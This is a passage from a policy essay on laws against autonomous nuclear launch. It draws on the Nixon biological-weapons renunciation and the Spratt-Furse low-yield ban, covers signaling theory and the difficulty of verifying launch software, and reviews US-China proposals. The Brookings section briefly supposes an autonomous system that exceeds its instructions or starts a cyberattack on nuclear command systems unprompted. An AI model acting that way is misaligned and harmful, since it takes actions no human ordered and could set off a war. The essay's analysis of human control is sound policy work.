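The exemption for simulations is the easiest to abuse, because a copy of a foreign launch system is also a design for a domestic one. The design would still exist under a rule that kept the copy physically separate from launch equipment, but the rule would give inspectors something to check and force a government that wanted to use the system to take another, plainly illegal step.

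Under this clause, a country could still build a Poseidon that left its submarine on a human order and went to a city chosen by a person, but not one that waited alone at sea or searched for ships to attack on its own. Drafters who also worried that a Poseidon could travel for days after launch could require any nuclear weapon that takes longer than, say, six hours to reach its target to disarm itself unless a person renews the order on the way. This rule would not affect ballistic missiles or a cruise missile that flew for three hours.

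The renewal rule would have military disadvantages. A vehicle that came near the surface to receive a signal would be easier to detect, and an enemy could try to jam the signal or destroy the people who send it. The rule might therefore defeat the purpose of a weapon meant to retaliate after its owner's leaders are dead. The United States has no known weapon of this kind, so it could adopt the rule without giving up anything it now has.

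## Two earlier unilateral research bans: biological weapons and low-yield warheads

The United States has twice banned part of its own weapons research without waiting for a rival to do the same. President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, and in 1993 Congress barred work on new nuclear warheads below five kilotons. The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons but secretly violated it until the country dissolved. No country appears to have matched the ban on low-yield warheads, which Congress repealed after ten years.

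### What Nixon gave up

Soon after taking office, Nixon ordered a study of American policy on chemical and biological weapons. According to his *Statement on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (Public Papers of the Presidents, 1969), nobody had reviewed the subject for more than 15 years. On November 25, 1969, he announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, arguing that their effects were unpredictable and perhaps uncontrollable.

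Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, sent the government detailed orders the same day, which appear in the Office of the Historian's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969). Nixon renounced both lethal biological weapons and those meant only to incapacitate, and told the secretary of defense to recommend how to dispose of existing stocks. He limited future work to "research and development for defensive purposes", such as immunization and safety measures. He kept chemical weapons to deter and retaliate against chemical attacks.

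The orders still allowed research into "offensive aspects" of biological agents if scientists needed it to work out defenses. To test a vaccine, for instance, a laboratory may have to grow the strain an enemy would use and expose animals to it. An outsider would struggle to distinguish this from weapons research. The exemption was probably unavoidable, because other countries might keep their own biological weapons, but it meant that whether research was banned depended largely on its purpose.

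The orders also left the status of toxins unclear. Toxins are poisons produced by living things but are not themselves alive, so officials could class them as either biological or chemical weapons. In February 1970, Nixon renounced toxins too, including those that chemists could make without any organism. If he had renounced only toxins taken from organisms, the Army could have kept the same poisons by synthesizing them.

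The government carried out the renunciation between 1970 and 1972. American and foreign journalists watched the disposal of the agents and munitions, and the National Cancer Institute took over some of the Army's laboratories (Zilinskas 2016, *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*). Nixon had also ordered an annual review by a committee of senior officials from several departments. Its chairman, Irwin, promised the president in *Annual Review of US Chemical Warfare and Biological Research Program* (1971) that the committee would keep monitoring the research and report again that November.

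These reviews apparently missed a violation. In 1975 a Senate committee led by Frank Church revealed that CIA officers had kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin despite Nixon's order. The amount was tiny for a military program, but the violation shows that a government can sincerely adopt a ban and still not know whether all its agencies are complying.

The renunciation also helped produce the Biological Weapons Convention. Britain had proposed a ban on biological warfare in August 1969, and Nixon's orders endorsed the principles of its draft. The Soviet Union at first wanted to cover chemical and biological weapons together, but in 1971 it accepted a treaty on biological weapons alone. Governments signed the convention in April 1972, and it took effect in March 1975. It prohibits developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons, but during the negotiations the United States and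 the Soviet Union removed the British draft's ban on research and its provisions for checking compliance.

### The secret Soviet program

The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since about 1928. Igor Domaradskij, a scientist in the program, claimed that by the late 1960s it was so unproductive that military commanders considered ending it. Instead, according to Zilinskas, the leadership decided between 1969 and 1971 to create a much larger program, which would use genetic engineering to make germs better suited to war than natural strains. It ran partly through a nominally civilian organization called Biopreparat and became by far the largest and most sophisticated biological weapons program in the world. The Bangor Daily News article *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) describes anthrax that resisted several drugs and "stealth" germs that were hard to detect.

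Outsiders had little firm evidence for years. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed dozens of people, but the Soviet government blamed tainted meat. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the program. Soviet leaders still debated how to maintain the cover-up despite American and British protests, according to documents summarized in History News Network's *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (2010). President Boris Yeltsin publicly admitted the violation in 1992.

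The existence of the Soviet program is well documented, but the reasons for it are not. The records remain classified, and the officers and officials who ran the program have denied either that it existed or that it was offensive. Most of what historians know comes from Biopreparat scientists, who did not take part in top-level decisions.

Even the date of the decision is uncertain. Zilinskas puts it between 1969 and 1971 in some passages and around 1972 in others, and the first of three known decrees on the program dates from 1973. If Soviet leaders made the decision before Nixon's announcement in November 1969, they cannot have been responding to it, although they still chose to continue the program afterwards.

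### Whether Soviet officials believed Nixon

The best contemporary evidence of Soviet doubt comes from August 1972, when Health Minister Boris Petrovsky and three other officials visited former American biological warfare facilities. Petrovsky afterwards complained about the "superficiality" of his visit. The conversion to cancer research had hardly begun, so the visitors saw the building much as the Army had left it. Nicholas Wade, who reported on the visit for *Science*, speculated that the visitors might still suspect secret weapons research.

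Scientists who had worked in the Soviet program later told Zilinskas and his co-author, Milton Leitenberg, about mandatory briefings by the KGB, the Soviet security service. Officers said the United States was still developing biological weapons, so the Soviet Union had to do the same. These interviews are better evidence of what the staff heard than of what the leadership believed. In testimony published in the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014), Leitenberg says that since 1949 Moscow had falsely accused the United States of using biological weapons. The briefings may have continued that propaganda, and some scientists took them as a crude appeal to patriotism.

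Zilinskas thinks the heads of Soviet intelligence must have known from their own sources that the United States had disarmed, but may not have told the officials and officers below them. This is plausible, since Soviet military intelligence is known to have sometimes exaggerated American capabilities, which helped generals obtain money. But he has no document showing what the intelligence chiefs knew or what they told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body.

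American intelligence made disbelief more reasonable by running a deception campaign suggesting that the United States had a secret biological weapons program. One channel was Dmitri Polyakov, a Soviet military intelligence general who secretly worked for the Americans and passed false information to Moscow. In *Polyakov's Run*, the former intelligence analyst Garthoff (2000) asked whether the Americans had been "a little too clever". The Soviet leadership stepped up its own program in January 1973, at about the time it received such reports.

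That timing does not prove the reports caused the expansion. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* reports that Leitenberg and Zilinskas call the deception "a horrendous mistake" but claim only that it may have reinforced an existing Soviet belief. The deception probably gave supporters of the program another argument, but nobody has shown that it changed a decision.

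The Soviet Union also had reasons for the program that did not depend on Nixon's honesty. Soviet biology had fallen far behind because Stalin and his successor, Nikita Khrushchev, had backed Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected genetics. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a prominent biochemist who advised the Politburo, apparently saw weapons work as a way to pay for the recovery. He reportedly said that nobody in the party's Central Committee would fund ten medicines, but "offer one weapon and you'll get full support". Pasechnik said that Ovchinnikov wrote to the Central Committee in 1970 or early 1971, urging it to use the new biotechnology for weapons, but Pasechnik never read the memorandum and learned of its contents from friends.

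Before the renunciation, Soviet officials cited the American program as a reason for their own. Zilinskas quotes Garthoff's account of a secret decree of August 1967 that called for Soviet preparations to correspond to American ones. If that reasoning still mattered in the early 1970s, a believable renunciation might have weakened the case for expanding the Soviet program. But Garthoff found only a reference to the decree in an archive's index, which is weak evidence of what Soviet leaders would have done.

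Soviet cheating does not prove that Nixon was wrong to give up biological weapons. The United States still had nuclear weapons to deter a biological attack and kept the research it needed for defense. It lost a weapon that Nixon considered dangerous to use and gained a treaty under which it could later accuse the Soviet Union of breaking the law.

### The Spratt-Furse provision

The ban on low-yield warheads was much narrower, but its wording is closer to what a legislature might write for autonomous nuclear weapons. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Air Force wanted a better way to destroy underground bunkers and reportedly asked the Los Alamos laboratory to study a very low-yield warhead. The Department of Energy, whose laboratories design American warheads, began studying such a weapon soon afterwards.

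According to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Weapon Initiatives*, the House Armed Services Committee objected because it feared that very small nuclear weapons would blur the line between conventional and nuclear war and make other countries more likely to use them. It also wanted to protect the diplomatic goals of extending the NPT and banning nuclear tests. The provision, named after Representatives John Spratt and Elizabeth Furse, became section 3136 of the FY1994 NDAA, which took effect on November 30, 1993.

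Congress first declared a policy against any American research or development that "could lead to the production" of a new low-yield warhead. It then forbade the secretary of energy to conduct such work or pay others to do it. It defined a low-yield weapon as one of less than five kilotons, a third of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The ban exempted weapons already in production, so the United States could keep its existing low-yield options.

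Congress allowed three other kinds of work:

- designing a device of less than five kilotons for a nuclear test
- modifying an existing weapon to fix safety or reliability problems
- research to address proliferation, which the negotiators said included studying foreign or terrorist designs, controlling exports and estimating the damage such weapons could do.

The exemption for test devices looks like a large loophole, since designers could learn much of what they would need for a weapon from such a device. It mattered less in practice because the United States had stopped nuclear testing in 1992. The proliferation exemption was more sensible, since scientists could hardly recognize a terrorist's bomb design if they were forbidden to study one.

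### What the laboratories could not be sure of

The five-kiloton limit was precise, but the phrase "could lead to" was vague, because almost any discovery about small nuclear explosions could lead to a weapon if someone later decided to build one. The Congressional Research Service noted that this wording might make a paper study, a computer model or an experiment with metals illegal.

In March 1999 the Department of Energy's general counsel advised that the law appeared to forbid any action that could result in such a weapon unless an exemption applied. She added that the legality of a particular project was "highly fact dependent". The advice was accurate but did little to help scientists plan their work.

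The uncertainty affected at least one government study, a Pentagon examination of ways to attack buried targets. The department's lawyers were unsure whether its laboratories were allowed to help. In the FY2001 defense act, Congress expressly permitted the limited research the study needed. The resulting report, dated July 2001, discussed the possible value of low-yield penetrating warheads but noted that the Pentagon had no formal requirement for a nuclear weapon to destroy chemical or biological stocks.

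The Bush administration made this uncertainty central to its case for repeal. Kucia reported in *Administration Seeks Repeal of Ban on Nuclear Weapon Research* that the Pentagon blamed the law for harming efforts to counter weapons of mass destruction. The administration said the law had a "chilling effect" on scientists, who could not explore the full range of technical options. It also wanted to train a new generation of weapon designers.

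The buried-targets study partly supports this argument, but design work had also declined for reasons other than the law. The laboratories wound down their advanced weapons teams in the mid-1990s because the Cold War had ended and the government had stopped developing new warheads. According to George Miller, a former weapons official at the Livermore laboratory, most of the proposed designs that would greatly reduce unintended damage had yields above five kilotons. Scientists could have studied those designs without violating the ban.

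Repeal did not bring a rush of new projects either. A manager at the National Nuclear Security Administration said in March 2004 that the Pentagon had not asked for any low-yield weapon research and that no money was set aside for it. The ban had probably made scientists more cautious, but there is little sign that it held back a weapon the armed forces urgently wanted.

### From ban to authorization

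The main dispute in the repeal debate was where research ends and development begins. The government divides work on a warhead into numbered phases. Through phase 2a, laboratories study concepts and compare designs. In phase 3, engineers turn the chosen design into something factories can produce, and the cost usually rises sharply.

In 2003 the House proposed using that boundary. Spratt's revised text would have allowed studies and design work but continued to ban the development and production of new weapons below five kilotons. In the Senate, Dianne Feinstein and Edward Kennedy tried to keep the original ban but lost 51 to 43. Jack Reed, later a sponsor of the 2026 bill on AI and nuclear launch, then proposed banning development engineering while allowing research. John Warner, the Republican chairman of the Armed Services Committee, offered a substitute that required specific authorization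 from Congress before development could begin.

Reed explained that his version would require an administration to get Congress to lift a prohibition, while Warner's would require it to get an authorization. The practical difference was small because Congress would have to vote either way, but Reed's version would have kept opposition to such weapons as US policy, while Warner's left the question open. The Senate chose Warner's version by 59 votes to 38, and the final act, signed on November 24, 2003, adopted it.

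The Congressional Research Service's *New Nuclear Warheads* explains that an administration must also request specific authorization and money for any new or modified warhead, whatever its yield. According to notes reproduced by CustomsMobile, a 2025 law repealed the section containing this rule, and similar provisions now appear elsewhere in the federal code.

These controls did not prevent the W76-2, a low-yield warhead for submarine missiles that the Trump administration proposed in its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review. On August 13 of that year, Congress authorized the Department of Energy to develop it. After Democrats won the House, some tried to stop its deployment. Space War's *House panel looks to block funds for low yield nuclear warheads* quoted Adam Smith, the new chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, saying he would like to "kill" the weapon. The attempt failed, and the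 Pentagon confirmed in February 2020 that the Navy had deployed the warhead.

Spratt-Furse might not have stopped the W76-2 even if the ban had still been in force. It covered only weapons with yields below five kilotons, and outside estimates put the warhead's secret yield at about five kilotons or slightly more. The Navy also obtained the W76-2 by modifying a warhead that had been in production long before 1993. The Pentagon's lawyers could have argued that it was therefore not a new weapon, although the modification had nothing to do with safety or reliability.

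### Whether anyone abroad noticed

Supporters of Spratt-Furse wanted other governments to notice it. The House committee told the secretary of energy to work with the president to discourage similar weapons abroad. Ten years later, opponents could still argue that no other nation had such a ban, so repealing it would only put the United States on an equal footing with other countries.

The broader diplomatic goals fared better at first. Governments extended the NPT indefinitely in 1995 and opened a treaty banning nuclear tests for signature in 1996, but India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998. Nothing suggests that Spratt-Furse made much difference to the extension or the treaty, and the American moratorium on testing was far more visible and directly relevant.

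The ban may also have been too limited to impress anyone. While it was in force, the United States kept bombs and cruise missiles with low-yield options, so foreign planners had to prepare for much the same American arsenal with or without it. Many non-specialists probably never heard of it.

Senators worried that repeal would have a greater effect abroad than the ban had. According to the Arms Control Association's *Congress Approves Research on New Nuclear Weapons*, Feinstein called the administration's plans "absolutely chilling and even diabolical", given what the United States was asking of other countries. The foreign ministers of seven countries, including Brazil, Egypt and Sweden, expressed deep concern about the development of new types of nuclear weapons. But they were responding to the general direction of nuclear policy, and it is unclear whether any objected to the repeal itself.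 In the repeal law, Congress required a report on whether repeal would harm American efforts against proliferation.

### The two bans compared

| Feature | Biological renunciation | Spratt-Furse |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Presidential order, followed by a treaty | Statute |
| What it ended | A working program with stocks of weapons | Early studies of a possible warhead |
| What it prohibited | Biological weapons, with research judged largely by its purpose | Research and development that "could lead to" a new warhead below five kilotons |
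| Main exemptions | Defensive research, including some research into offensive aspects | Test devices, safety and reliability work, and research on proliferation |
| Checking | Annual internal reviews, press access to the disposal and a brief Soviet visit | Government lawyers and congressional control of budgets |
| Durability | Still in force | Repealed after ten years |
| Effect abroad | A treaty that the Soviet Union secretly broke | No known matching ban |

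The presidential order outlasted the statute, although statutes are usually harder to reverse. This is partly because a president who wanted biological weapons again would have to withdraw from the treaty. The Army had also destroyed its stocks and lost its laboratories, so few people in the government had an interest in reviving the program. By contrast, the weapon laboratories that Spratt-Furse restricted stayed open, and the armed forces remained interested in attacking bunkers. No comparable group in the United States has an interest in autonomous nuclear weapons yet.

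The two bans also had different problems with definitions. Nixon's was hard to apply because the same experiment could serve either a vaccine or a weapon. Congress avoided that problem by defining small warheads by their yield in kilotons, but created another by banning any research that might eventually lead to them. Autonomous weapons have no comparable unit of measurement, so a law banning research that "could lead to" one would have both problems.

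### What carries over to autonomous nuclear weapons

The most useful precedent is the distinction Congress made in 2003 between studying a weapon and engineering one. Work on launch software would move from study to engineering when someone connects a program to launch equipment.

If a ban cannot pass, Congress could fall back on Warner's authorization rule and require a specific vote before anyone begins such a connection. Supporters of a ban would consider this too weak, since a future Congress might approve the connection, as Congress did with the W76-2. But a president would at least have to ask openly, and members who might reject a permanent ban could still support the rule.

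Budget control would be less effective against launch software than it was against warheads. Engineering a warhead typically costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so Congress can require a separate budget line and see when the work begins. A few programmers could write a simple launch program for so little money that no budget line would reveal it.

Software also leaves far less physical evidence than a biological weapons program. The Soviet Union needed production plants and an open-air test site on an island in the Aral Sea, and the accident at Sverdlovsk exposed one of its plants. Even so, Western governments lacked an insider's account of the program until Pasechnik defected. Launch software can run on ordinary computers in an office, and a failed test would not make people nearby ill. Outsiders would therefore depend even more on insiders to report violations.

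Publicly destroying such software would also prove little. Journalists could watch the Army destroy germs and munitions, and replacing them would have required factories and time. Journalists watching the Pentagon delete a launch program could not know whether a copy remained on another computer. Even if no copy remained, the programmers who wrote it could probably write it much faster the second time. Removing specialized equipment that links a computer to missiles would prove more, though a government could secretly replace that as well.

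A government would also find it harder to dispel suspicion that banned research had moved elsewhere. According to Zilinskas, Russian officials have long claimed that the United States closed its biological weapons laboratories and gave the forbidden work to universities and companies. A tour of the closed laboratories could not disprove this. With AI, the suspicion would be more plausible because private companies develop the most capable models and the armed forces already use them. A ban should therefore cover contractors as well as government laboratories, as Spratt-Furse did by forbidding the secretary of energy to "provide for" the work.

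Finally, a government that adopts a ban should not let its intelligence agencies pretend that it is cheating. They could be strongly tempted to, because a rival who believed the government had a secret automatic retaliation system might be less willing to attack. But that belief would also give the rival's weapons designers a reason to build one. A legislature could forbid such deception in the same law as the ban and require the heads of the intelligence agencies to confirm each year, in a classified report, that they have not done so.

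## Whether such rules reassure a rival

A government that adopts these rules only to restrain its successors can ignore how other countries interpret them. If it also wants to reassure a rival, it has to consider what the rival would conclude from a law about a command system the rival cannot see.

### Costly signals

The political scientist Andrew Kydd, in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), treats trust as the belief that the other side would rather return cooperation than exploit it. A state can strengthen that belief with a costly signal, an act that a hostile state would be less willing to take. The act must be demanding enough to deter a state that is only pretending to be cooperative, but not so dangerous that a well-meaning state would not risk it.

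By this standard, a bare promise to keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons is a poor signal. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) notes that governments have found it relatively easy to disavow an algorithm that launches nuclear weapons on its own. A government that secretly planned such a system could disavow it just as easily.

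Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways for leaders to make their intentions credible. They can tie their hands, so that they would suffer politically at home if they went back on their word, or they can sink costs by spending money in advance, such as on mobilizing troops. Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, traces the idea of tying hands to the economist Thomas Schelling, who worked in the 1950s on how the United States could credibly threaten to fight for distant interests.

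A law requiring human approval for nuclear use could reassure a rival mainly by constraining future presidents. Passing it requires little sacrifice, but a president who later wanted automatic launch would have to break the law or ask Congress to repeal it. A government could make a sacrifice up front by dismantling an automatic launch system, but the United States doesn't have one.

Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* adds two kinds of cost. The sender incurs installment costs over time, whereas it incurs reducible costs up front and partly recovers them by keeping its word. In Quek's experiments, all four kinds of cost could make a signal more credible when they were high, but reducible costs could do so even when they were low. A nuclear-armed state might incur a reducible cost by building spare command posts for human officers, which would lose much of their value if the state later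 automated the launch.

A law can also bind a government without revealing the government's intentions. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, points out that scholars often confused commitment with signaling before Fearon separated them. The nuclear clause in the Senate's draft of the FY2027 defense act illustrates the difference. A president who wanted automatic launch might still sign the act because the armed forces need the rest of it. A rival would then learn almost nothing about that president's intentions from the signature, but the clause would still restrict what the president could lawfully do.

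### How much a law should change a rival's mind

Suppose a rival thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a state is restrained, meaning that it has no plan to automate nuclear launches. The state then passes a law against doing so. If *p* is the rival's initial belief, *a* the share of restrained states that would pass such a law and *b* the share of unrestrained states that would, Bayes' rule gives the new belief as

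pa / (pa + (1 − p)b).

If 90 percent of restrained states and 60 percent of unrestrained ones would pass a law, its passage raises a rival's belief that the state is restrained from 50 percent to 0.45 / 0.75, or 60 percent. If the figures for a second law are 80 and 10 percent, the belief rises to 0.40 / 0.45, or about 89 percent. Fewer restrained states would pass the second law, presumably because it is more demanding, but its passage is much stronger evidence of restraint because hardly any unrestrained state would accept it.

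| Law | Restrained states that would pass it | Unrestrained states that would pass it | Rival's belief if it passes | Rival's belief if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to accept | 90% | 60% | 60% | 20% |
| Demanding | 80% | 10% | 89% | 18% |

The last column shows that even proposing such a law carries a risk. If the proposal failed and a rival took this as a deliberate choice, the rival would become much more suspicious. The real effect should be smaller, because legislatures drop clauses for many other reasons. But a bill's defeat looks worse when its sponsors have advertised it as proof of peaceful intentions.

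A rival that starts out more suspicious also ends up less convinced. If its initial belief were 20 percent, the easy law would raise it only to 27 percent and the demanding law to 67 percent.

Whether the change matters depends on what the rival would do differently. Suppose the rival is deciding whether to forgo automatic launch itself, and believes with probability p that the other state is restrained. Its own restraint gains it G if the other state is also restrained and loses it D if not. Restraint is the better choice if pG > (1 − p)D, which means p must exceed D / (D + G). If the loss is three times the gain, the rival needs to be more than 75 percent confident that the other state is restrained. A rival that starts at 50 percent would pass that threshold under the demanding law but not under the easy one.

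Nobody has measured any of these shares, so the numbers are only a guide to what to look for. A human approval law like the Senate text is probably closer to the easy case, because it permits almost everything the Pentagon now does and leaves some room for a president to arm a system in advance. A ban on developing launch systems, with inspectors and protection for engineers who report violations, would be closer to the demanding case.

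### The argument and its five premises

The case for expecting reassurance from a domestic law rests on five claims:

1. The rival fears that a machine might start a nuclear attack.
2. The rival can see the law and understand what it forbids.
3. The law would still bind the government in a crisis.
4. The law would be hard to repeal.
5. The rival can check whether the government is complying.

Rivals seem to worry more about a deliberate first strike than about a launch without human approval. Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won't discuss China's growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) identifies China's nuclear build-up and Golden Dome, the missile defense project President Trump announced in 2025, as the two main irritants between Washington and Beijing. *Modernizing Arms Control* (Guerra, 2024) reports that China sees American long-range precision missiles in East Asia as a significant threat to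 its ability to retaliate. A human approval law would restrict neither Golden Dome nor these missiles, and it would leave a president as free as before to order a first strike.

The law also would not restrict the uses of AI that a rival has most reason to fear. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, warns that AI combined with advanced sensors might one day locate missile submarines, which would tempt an enemy to try a disarming first strike. Such a strike would comply with the law as long as a human ordered it.

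Another difficulty is that some states, such as North Korea, may want automatic retaliation whether or not their enemies automate anything. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a podcast with two former American arms control officials, discusses why Russia, unlike the United States, needs an automated chain of command. If that is right, an American law would not change Russia's main motive for automating.

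Supporters can answer that a rival may fear both a deliberate attack and an accidental one, and that the fears reinforce each other. A Chinese officer who expects an American first strike is more likely to mistake a malfunction for the start of one. Chinese experts also appear to take the subject seriously. Sun, in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, describes Biden and Xi's 2024 statement as drawing "a clear red line". The law could therefore reduce a real fear, but critics are right that it would not reduce the largest one.

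A rival can read a published statute, but not the classified procedures that apply it or the legal opinions that interpret it. A careful reader would also notice what the statute leaves out. Guerra, who recommends an American law as a confidence-building measure toward China, describes the 2023 bill as requiring human oversight of everything that informs or executes a launch, but the bill's text was much narrower. A Chinese lawyer who had heard that description and then read the text might trust the United States less. Sponsors could avoid this by describing the law accurately and publishing examples of what it permits and forbids.

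A rival has little reason to rely on a ban on use alone, since a president could ignore it in a crisis. A ban on development is more reassuring, provided the rival believes there is no system to switch on.

China may doubt that a US law on nuclear launch would last, because it has seen the United States abandon stronger commitments. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and according to Guerra, American missile defenses then prompted China to develop hypersonic gliders and multiple-warhead missiles to get through them. Congress could repeal a nuclear launch law with a single line in a very long defense act.

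But a law can be useful to a rival even if it is not permanent. The treaty required six months' notice of withdrawal, which gave other countries time to prepare. The public repeal of a statute would also give warning, though perhaps only a few months if the forbidden system was a crude launch computer. Congress could require a year between repeal and the start of any work, though a later Congress could repeal that delay too.

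If a rival's analyst gave each of the first four claims an 80 percent chance of being true and treated them as independent, the chance that all four were true would be only 41 percent. The argument as a whole is therefore less certain than any one of its parts, and the claim about checking compliance is the weakest. The law can still have value if one claim is weak, since a law that lasted only ten years would still reassure a rival for those ten years.

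### Why software is harder to count than missiles

Satellites can photograph missile silos and submarines under construction and observe missile tests. Lin argues that AI work has no comparable visible signs, because it takes place indoors and civilian developers do most of it. Even inspectors inside the building could not tell what a computer was doing without reading the code actually running on it, and a determined government could easily disguise the code's purpose. Lin concludes that an international agreement to limit AI in nuclear command would be "fundamentally unverifiable".

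Machine learning makes software harder to inspect. Conventional software consists of explicit instructions that an inspector could in principle follow, but a learned model consists largely of a vast set of numbers that even its developers usually cannot interpret. An inspector with the complete model might still not know how it would respond to signs of an attack.

Inspectors would also find it hard to know where to look. According to the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 nuclear command systems, and many other military networks and sensors feed into them or could. Engineers could copy a program to any of these machines after the inspectors left.

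A dangerous violation of these rules can also be much smaller than a dangerous violation of a missile treaty. A government that hides one missile from a treaty covering hundreds gains very little, so inspectors only need to detect cheating on a large scale. But one automatic launch computer, connected to the right transmitter, could start a war. Suppose a state has 45 command posts and inspectors visit 10 chosen at random. If five posts had a forbidden connection, the inspectors would have a 73 percent chance of visiting at least one of them. If only one post had it, the chance would fall to 22 percent, and the inspectors would still have to recognize the connection when they saw it.

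Finally, inspections can endanger the state that permits them. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that monitoring thorough enough to catch cheating may also expose military weaknesses. The problem is acute for launch systems, because proving that humans control them could show a rival exactly how orders reach the missiles, and therefore what to bomb or hack.

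### What a government could show instead

Lin's conclusion applies to limits on AI throughout nuclear command. The narrower claim that no machine can issue a launch order is easier to support with evidence, but a rival still could not fully confirm it.

A government could begin by publishing or privately explaining its procedures, including who holds the codes, how many people must act and what happens if contact with the leadership is lost. The United States already discloses some of this. A rival's intelligence services can check a detailed account against intercepted messages and defectors' reports, so a false account might be exposed. Without disclosure, outsiders may know very little, as when the Soviet Union kept silent about Perimeter.

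Exercises would also let foreign officers watch a missile crew receive a mock order, check it against codes made for the exercise and turn their keys. The officers would learn that the crew can launch by hand and practices doing so, but not whether a computer could launch the same missiles without the crew, which is the fact in dispute.

Physical barriers come closer than laws to reassuring a rival. A government could keep the software that analyzes warnings on computers with no wired or wireless connection to launch equipment, so that a person would have to carry any order from one to the other. An inspector could trace cables and look for transmitters without reading any code. New START, the US-Russian treaty that expired in February 2026, is a partial precedent because it let inspectors count the warheads on a missile while covers hid their design.

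A barrier between the warning software and the missiles would also protect the country that owns them, because a fault or an intruder in the software could not reach the missiles. As evidence for a rival, the barrier is limited because inspectors would see only the sites they visited, on the days they were there, and technicians could add a connection later. Seals and repeat visits would make cheating riskier. The barrier would also not stop a president who believed a false warning from ordering a launch.

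Commercial practice could help with the software still used for analysis. Perry World House notes that because much AI comes from private companies, the standards and testing practices used to govern it are already partly public. A government could commit to testing its warning software by a published method without disclosing the software.

Expert exchanges can clarify what each side means by its terms, though they don't directly verify anything. Since 2019, the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy have run an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security. Participants found early on that they lacked shared definitions, according to Brookings (2025). Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* says the two teams then compiled parallel glossaries so that each could understand precisely what the other meant. The research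 group CNAS (2026) has suggested moving government talks on AI in nuclear operations to working-level experts.

Such experts might also design the inspections. Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi summit in Beijing should make shared AI risks a priority* describes how American and Soviet specialists worked together on satellite monitoring, on-site inspection and exchanges of missile data. The comparison is imperfect because those specialists worked on weapons that inspectors could see. Even so, experts from both sides could jointly test whether inspectors can find a hidden connection in a mock command post, which would need no real launch equipment and reveal few secrets.

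### The Brookings proposals of September 2026

Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* presents an American and a Chinese perspective on steps the two countries could take. Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai, both participants in the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue, published the proposals shortly before Trump and Xi were due to meet in Washington in September 2026.

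The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* reports that their proposals differ in scope. Sisson argued that only humans should have the authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. An autonomous system might malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control, and the country under attack might be unable to tell whether its rival had ordered it.

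Jiang proposed explicit red lines against AI that independently decides to use nuclear weapons or autonomously attacks nuclear command systems. He also wanted protection for energy, finance and healthcare, and a shared definition of "meaningful human control". Without that definition, he warned, the two countries could use identical language to justify different levels of machine autonomy. The American bills show that this can happen even within one legislature.

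The cyberattack proposals cover intrusions into a rival's nuclear command network, which a law about a state's own launches leaves out. A country that fears a first strike would probably treat such an intrusion as the beginning of one. If software had started the intrusion unprompted, the country might retaliate for an attack nobody had ordered. A legislature could require human approval for these cyberattacks in its own law, without waiting for an international agreement. A rival would still have to fear intrusions that humans ordered, and it could verify this rule no more easily than a rule about launches.

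Jiang also proposed a military hotline for AI incidents, so that one government could tell the other that an operation was accidental, unauthorized or still under investigation. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University has questioned the value of the existing hotline. Chinese officials refused to answer American calls about a suspected spy balloon in February 2023, and she argues that they will not talk until their top leaders have agreed on a response, which may take days. A new line would have the same problem unless Beijing authorized officers in advance to give at least a short factual reply.

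Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals. Experts in the same dialogue had agreed on human control of nuclear launch decisions before Biden and Xi endorsed the principle in 2024, as Brookings points out. This shows that the dialogue can identify positions both governments can accept, though it does not prove that the experts persuaded the leaders.

### Acting alone or waiting for a match

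MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, argue that in 2024 neither country made its restraint depend on the other's. Each favored human control for its own reasons, and diplomats negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement. MacCarthy and Schonander recommend the same approach for talks on AI risks generally, with each side sharing what it does and acting in parallel, without trading one restriction for another.

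This approach suits a human approval law well, since a government may want the law for its own protection whatever its rivals do. A domestic law also offers assurance to every rival at once, whereas an agreement with China would offer none to Russia. And it requires nothing from Beijing, which has argued that AI safety should not become a pretext for technological barriers.

The United States would lose little bargaining power by banning automatic launch on its own, because a threat to build a system that would endanger its owner is not very believable. Critics would say that after such a ban, China and Russia would no longer have to offer anything in return for it. A state that really wanted automatic retaliation to protect a small arsenal would give up more by acting alone.

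Congress could instead make its law conditional. The ban might take effect only after the president certified that China had adopted one too, or lapse if the president found that a rival had deployed an autonomous system. Either version would give the rival a reason to hold back, but would depend on a finding about secret software that nobody can easily check. A president who wanted to escape the ban could report that the rival had cheated.

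Conditions also weaken a ban as a signal of restraint, because an unrestrained government could readily pass a ban it never expected to take effect. Suppose 90 percent of restrained states and 85 percent of unrestrained ones would pass the conditional law. A rival that initially saw a 50 percent chance that a state was restrained would raise that estimate to only about 51 percent after the state passed the law.

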